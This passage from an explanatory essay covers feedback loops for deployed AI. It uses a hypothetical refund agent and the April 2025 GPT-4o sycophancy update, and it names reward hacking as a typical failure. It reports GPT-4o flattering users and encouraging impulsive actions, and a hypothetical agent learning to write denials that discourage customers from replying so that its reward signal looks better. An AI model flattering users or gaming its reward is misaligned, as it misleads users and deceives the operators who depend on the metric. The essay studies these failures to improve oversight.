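A slow loop doesn't necessarily question the system's goals. Trace2Policy treats the auditors' decisions as correct, so if those decisions were systematically unfair to one side, the rules would be unfair in the same way. According to a comment in the system's code, wrongly rejecting a case is better than wrongly approving one, because people can review a rejection but can't undo an approval. That may well be right, but it is a policy choice about who should bear the consequences of mistakes. The person responsible for the policy should make that choice openly and revisit it if rejected customers rarely get a review.

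Argyris argues that organisations often suppress such questions without realising it, especially when the answer could get someone into trouble. He describes a newspaper whose senior managers competed with each other and hoped that a new financial information system would reduce the conflict. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were hidden in the new system. According to the infed profile, Argyris and his associates did most of the research behind his theory, so the theory is better as a warning than as proof of how often this happens.

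He also observes that senior managers tend to see abstract figures, while local staff see individual cases and how they arose. An incident review needs the figures to show how common a problem is, and the cases to show details that the retailer's monthly error rate would miss, such as a customer having sent the carrier's delivery notice three times before anyone opened it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

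On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

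An invented example shows how a small change in weight can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and has a 90% chance. The combined reward is

reward = main score + weight × chance of a thumbs-up

With a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.92 and the flattering one 0.88. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.15 to 1.10, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

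Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and people liked the new model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Users were also more likely to return to this version daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for the problem, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between favourable figures and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

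The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the first days missed

| Evidence | When it arrived | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
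| A/B test | Before release | Users liked the new version and returned more often |
| Expert testers | Before release | Something was wrong with the model's manner |
| Public complaints | 25 to 27 April | Many users found the flattery absurd |
| OpenAI's review | By 2 May | The combined changes had probably weakened the main reward, and no launch test measured sycophancy |
| New York Times investigation | November 2025 | The restored version was also too agreeable |

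The complaints led to a correction within days, so the fast loop worked once the update was public. But it was still unclear why the A/B test had been so favourable. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become irritating when they are everywhere. The AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer.

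The rollback was also incomplete. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was itself sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Over the spring and summer, ChatGPT uncritically echoed some people's ideas back to them. The journalists found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises were or how many the chatbot caused, but thumbs-up ratings could not have measured this kind of harm.

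A small A/B test would have been unlikely to detect it in any case. After releasing GPT-5, a less agreeable model, in August, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, and their conversations would barely affect an average.

Some slower evidence already existed from autumn 2024, when researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This finding should have made OpenAI cautious about treating users returning often as a sign of success, even though it doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. OpenAI acknowledges that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

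### New launch rules and an old goal

OpenAI changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and consider a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

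These rules should help with problems other than flattery, because they let testers stop a release over something the figures don't show. A new prompt or a retrained model would have fixed only the flattery.

It is less clear how far OpenAI changed the goal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said OpenAI cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent, but still tracked whether they returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

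Long-term satisfaction isn't enough to show whether a chatbot helps its users either. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). A person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything, so OpenAI also needs evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as clinicians' assessments of conversations.

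### How delay causes over-correction

A team that acts on old figures can make matters worse even if its figures are accurate and every correction works. Suppose the refund agent has denied 100 too many requests a day for several weeks. Each week, the team relaxes the agent's rules to remove a fixed share of the error it sees, but its figures are two weeks old. Then

next week's error = this week's error − share × error two weeks ago

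A negative error means that the agent approves too many requests.

| Week | Share of 0.1 | Share of 0.3 | Share of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| 4 | 61 | −11 | −131 |
| 6 | 46 | −26 | −26 |
| 9 | 30 | −8 | 156 |
| 14 | 15 | 5 | −182 |

With a share of 0.7, the first correction reduces the error from 100 to 30. The figures still show 100 for the next two weeks, so the team removes another 70 each time, and the agent ends up approving 110 too many requests. Once the figures show this, the team reverses course and overshoots in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. With a share of 0.1, the error shrinks smoothly but takes about five weeks to halve.

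The limit of stability for figures that are d weeks old is

largest stable share = 2 × sin(90° / (2d + 1))

For two-week-old figures, this gives 2 × sin(18°), or about 0.62. At exactly that share, the error would swing by the same amount forever, in a ten-week cycle. To avoid any overshoot, the share has to stay below about 0.15. If the figures are four weeks old, as they would be if the retailer waited for most complaints, the stability limit falls to 0.35.

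The delay causes the problem. With up-to-date figures, correcting 70% of the error each time would reduce it from 100 to 30, then 9, then 3. A team with old figures can get the same sequence by making one correction and waiting until the figures show its full effect. If it corrects 70% of the error every three weeks, the error falls to 9 by week 4, compared with 61 if it corrects 10% every week. Waiting feels like neglect when the figures still look bad, so the team should write down in advance when it expects to see an improvement.

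In practice, nobody knows exactly how much a new rule will change, and a correction can overshoot even without a delay if the rule is too broad. Zha and colleagues found this when they applied their method to questions about hearsay, the legal term for an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it says. Their first revision helped three models recognise ordinary hearsay. But on statements offered for some other purpose, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 93% to 50%, because the new rules treated too many of them as hearsay. A second revision raised it to 100%. This category had only 14 test cases, and the team had used errors on some test cases to write the first revision, so the final score probably overstates how well the rules work. Still, accuracy fell and recovered in all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

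### Fast and slow loops compared

| | Fast loop | Slow loop |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Clicks, ratings, edits that users keep | Verified complaints, inspections, audits, repeat purchases |
| What the operator can learn | Which version gets a better response within hours | Whether decisions were right, how they affected people, and whether the goal is sensible |
| What stays invisible | Late effects, and people who leave without reacting | Faults too brief to show up in monthly figures, and the effect of any one small change |
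| Typical failure | Reward hacking | Over-correction, or crediting the wrong change |
| Who learns | Mainly the model | Mainly the team |

Whether the model or the team does the learning matters when the operator replaces the model. Cursor's live training adjusted Composer's weights, and a new model doesn't inherit those adjustments unless the company trains them in again. OpenAI's launch rules, by contrast, apply to whatever model comes next. But people forget and change jobs, so a team keeps what it has learned only if it records the reason for each rule along with the rule.

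### Letting slow outcomes govern the fast signal

A fast loop needs a signal that arrives quickly, but only slow outcomes can show whether that signal means what the operator thinks it does. Suppose the retailer wants to use silence as its signal, counting a customer as silent if they don't write again within a day. In March, before any training on this signal, 80% of customers stay silent. Later checks find that the agent made the wrong decision in 2% of the silent cases and 12% of the others, or 4% overall, so silence looks like a reasonable sign of a correct decision.

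The retailer then lets the fast loop adjust the agent's wording to produce more silence. By June, 90% of customers stay silent, but the agent has wrongly decided 4% of those cases and 9% of the others. The overall error rate is 90% × 4% + 10% × 9% = 4.5%. The fast signal has improved while the decisions have got worse, perhaps because the agent has learned to write denials that discourage a reply. As with Meta's heart reactions, the retailer couldn't have predicted this from the March check, so it has to repeat the check on the current version, using a random sample of requests.

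If the check fails, the retailer must change the reward as well as the agent. If engineers only restore the old wording, the fast loop will start removing it again within hours.

### Keeping fast changes within bounds

The fast loop should be able to change only things whose effects its signal can measure. At the retailer, that includes requests for photographs but not the 30-day rule, the payment limits or the explanation of how to appeal. The retailer could also pause the loop if the denial rate moves outside a set range, such as 18% to 22%.

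Limits on each change aren't enough, because small losses can add up. Suppose a release passes if accuracy falls by no more than 0.1 points from the previous version. A loop that releases every five hours makes 144 releases in 30 days, so accuracy could fall by more than 14 points while every release passes its test. Comparing each version with a fixed reference from several months ago prevents this. The retailer should replace the reference only after a slow review has confirmed that the newer version is better.

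People have to be able to change the bounds, but on a different schedule from the loop. The retailer might recheck the fast signal every month, review the bounds every quarter, and reconsider the refund policy twice a year. A serious incident should trigger an immediate review.

### Measuring long-run effects with a holdout

Hundreds of small changes could eventually drive customers away, even if the fast loop has a sound signal and sensible bounds. To check for this, the retailer can assign a random 5% of customers to an agent without the fast loop's changes and keep them on it for six months. If 64% of these customers buy again, compared with 62% of the rest, the changes have probably driven some customers away. Detecting a difference of this size requires about 9,100 customers per group. If each request comes from a different customer, the 5% group would gain 15,000 customers in 30 days.

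The retailer should still give the holdout essential repairs, such as the fix to the date field. Withholding that fix would be wrong because customers would be denied valid refunds for six months, and it would also mix the effect of the date fault into the comparison. If both groups get the repairs, the fast loop's changes remain the main difference between them.

A holdout shows only the combined effect of all the changes. If that effect is bad, the retailer can restore the reference version for everyone and test the largest changes separately to look for the cause.

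### When everything else changes too

The main weakness of a slow loop is that other things change while the operator waits. Suppose the retailer revises its refund policy in April, and by October the share of customers who buy again has fallen from 64% to 60%. Meanwhile, it has raised prices and changed carriers, and a competitor has opened. Comparing April with October can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of these other changes. A holdout group kept on the old policy can, because it faced the same prices, carriers and competitors as the other customers.

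A holdout may be impossible because a new policy has to apply to everyone or the law requires it on a fixed date. The retailer can sometimes still introduce the policy in a few randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the others over the same months. If it can't, it should treat a before-and-after difference as weak evidence and look for details that would distinguish the possible causes. For example, if the refund policy drove customers away, the decline should be larger among those who asked for a refund than among those who never did.

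Slow loops also provide few chances to learn. A monthly loop allows 12 corrections a year, while a five-hour loop allows about 1,750. By the time six months of outcomes arrive, the operator may have replaced the model that made the decisions. The old error rate is then weak evidence about the new model, but the retailer can still reuse the late-parcel tests, the evidence that silence is a poor signal, and what it has learned about how customers respond to strict denials.
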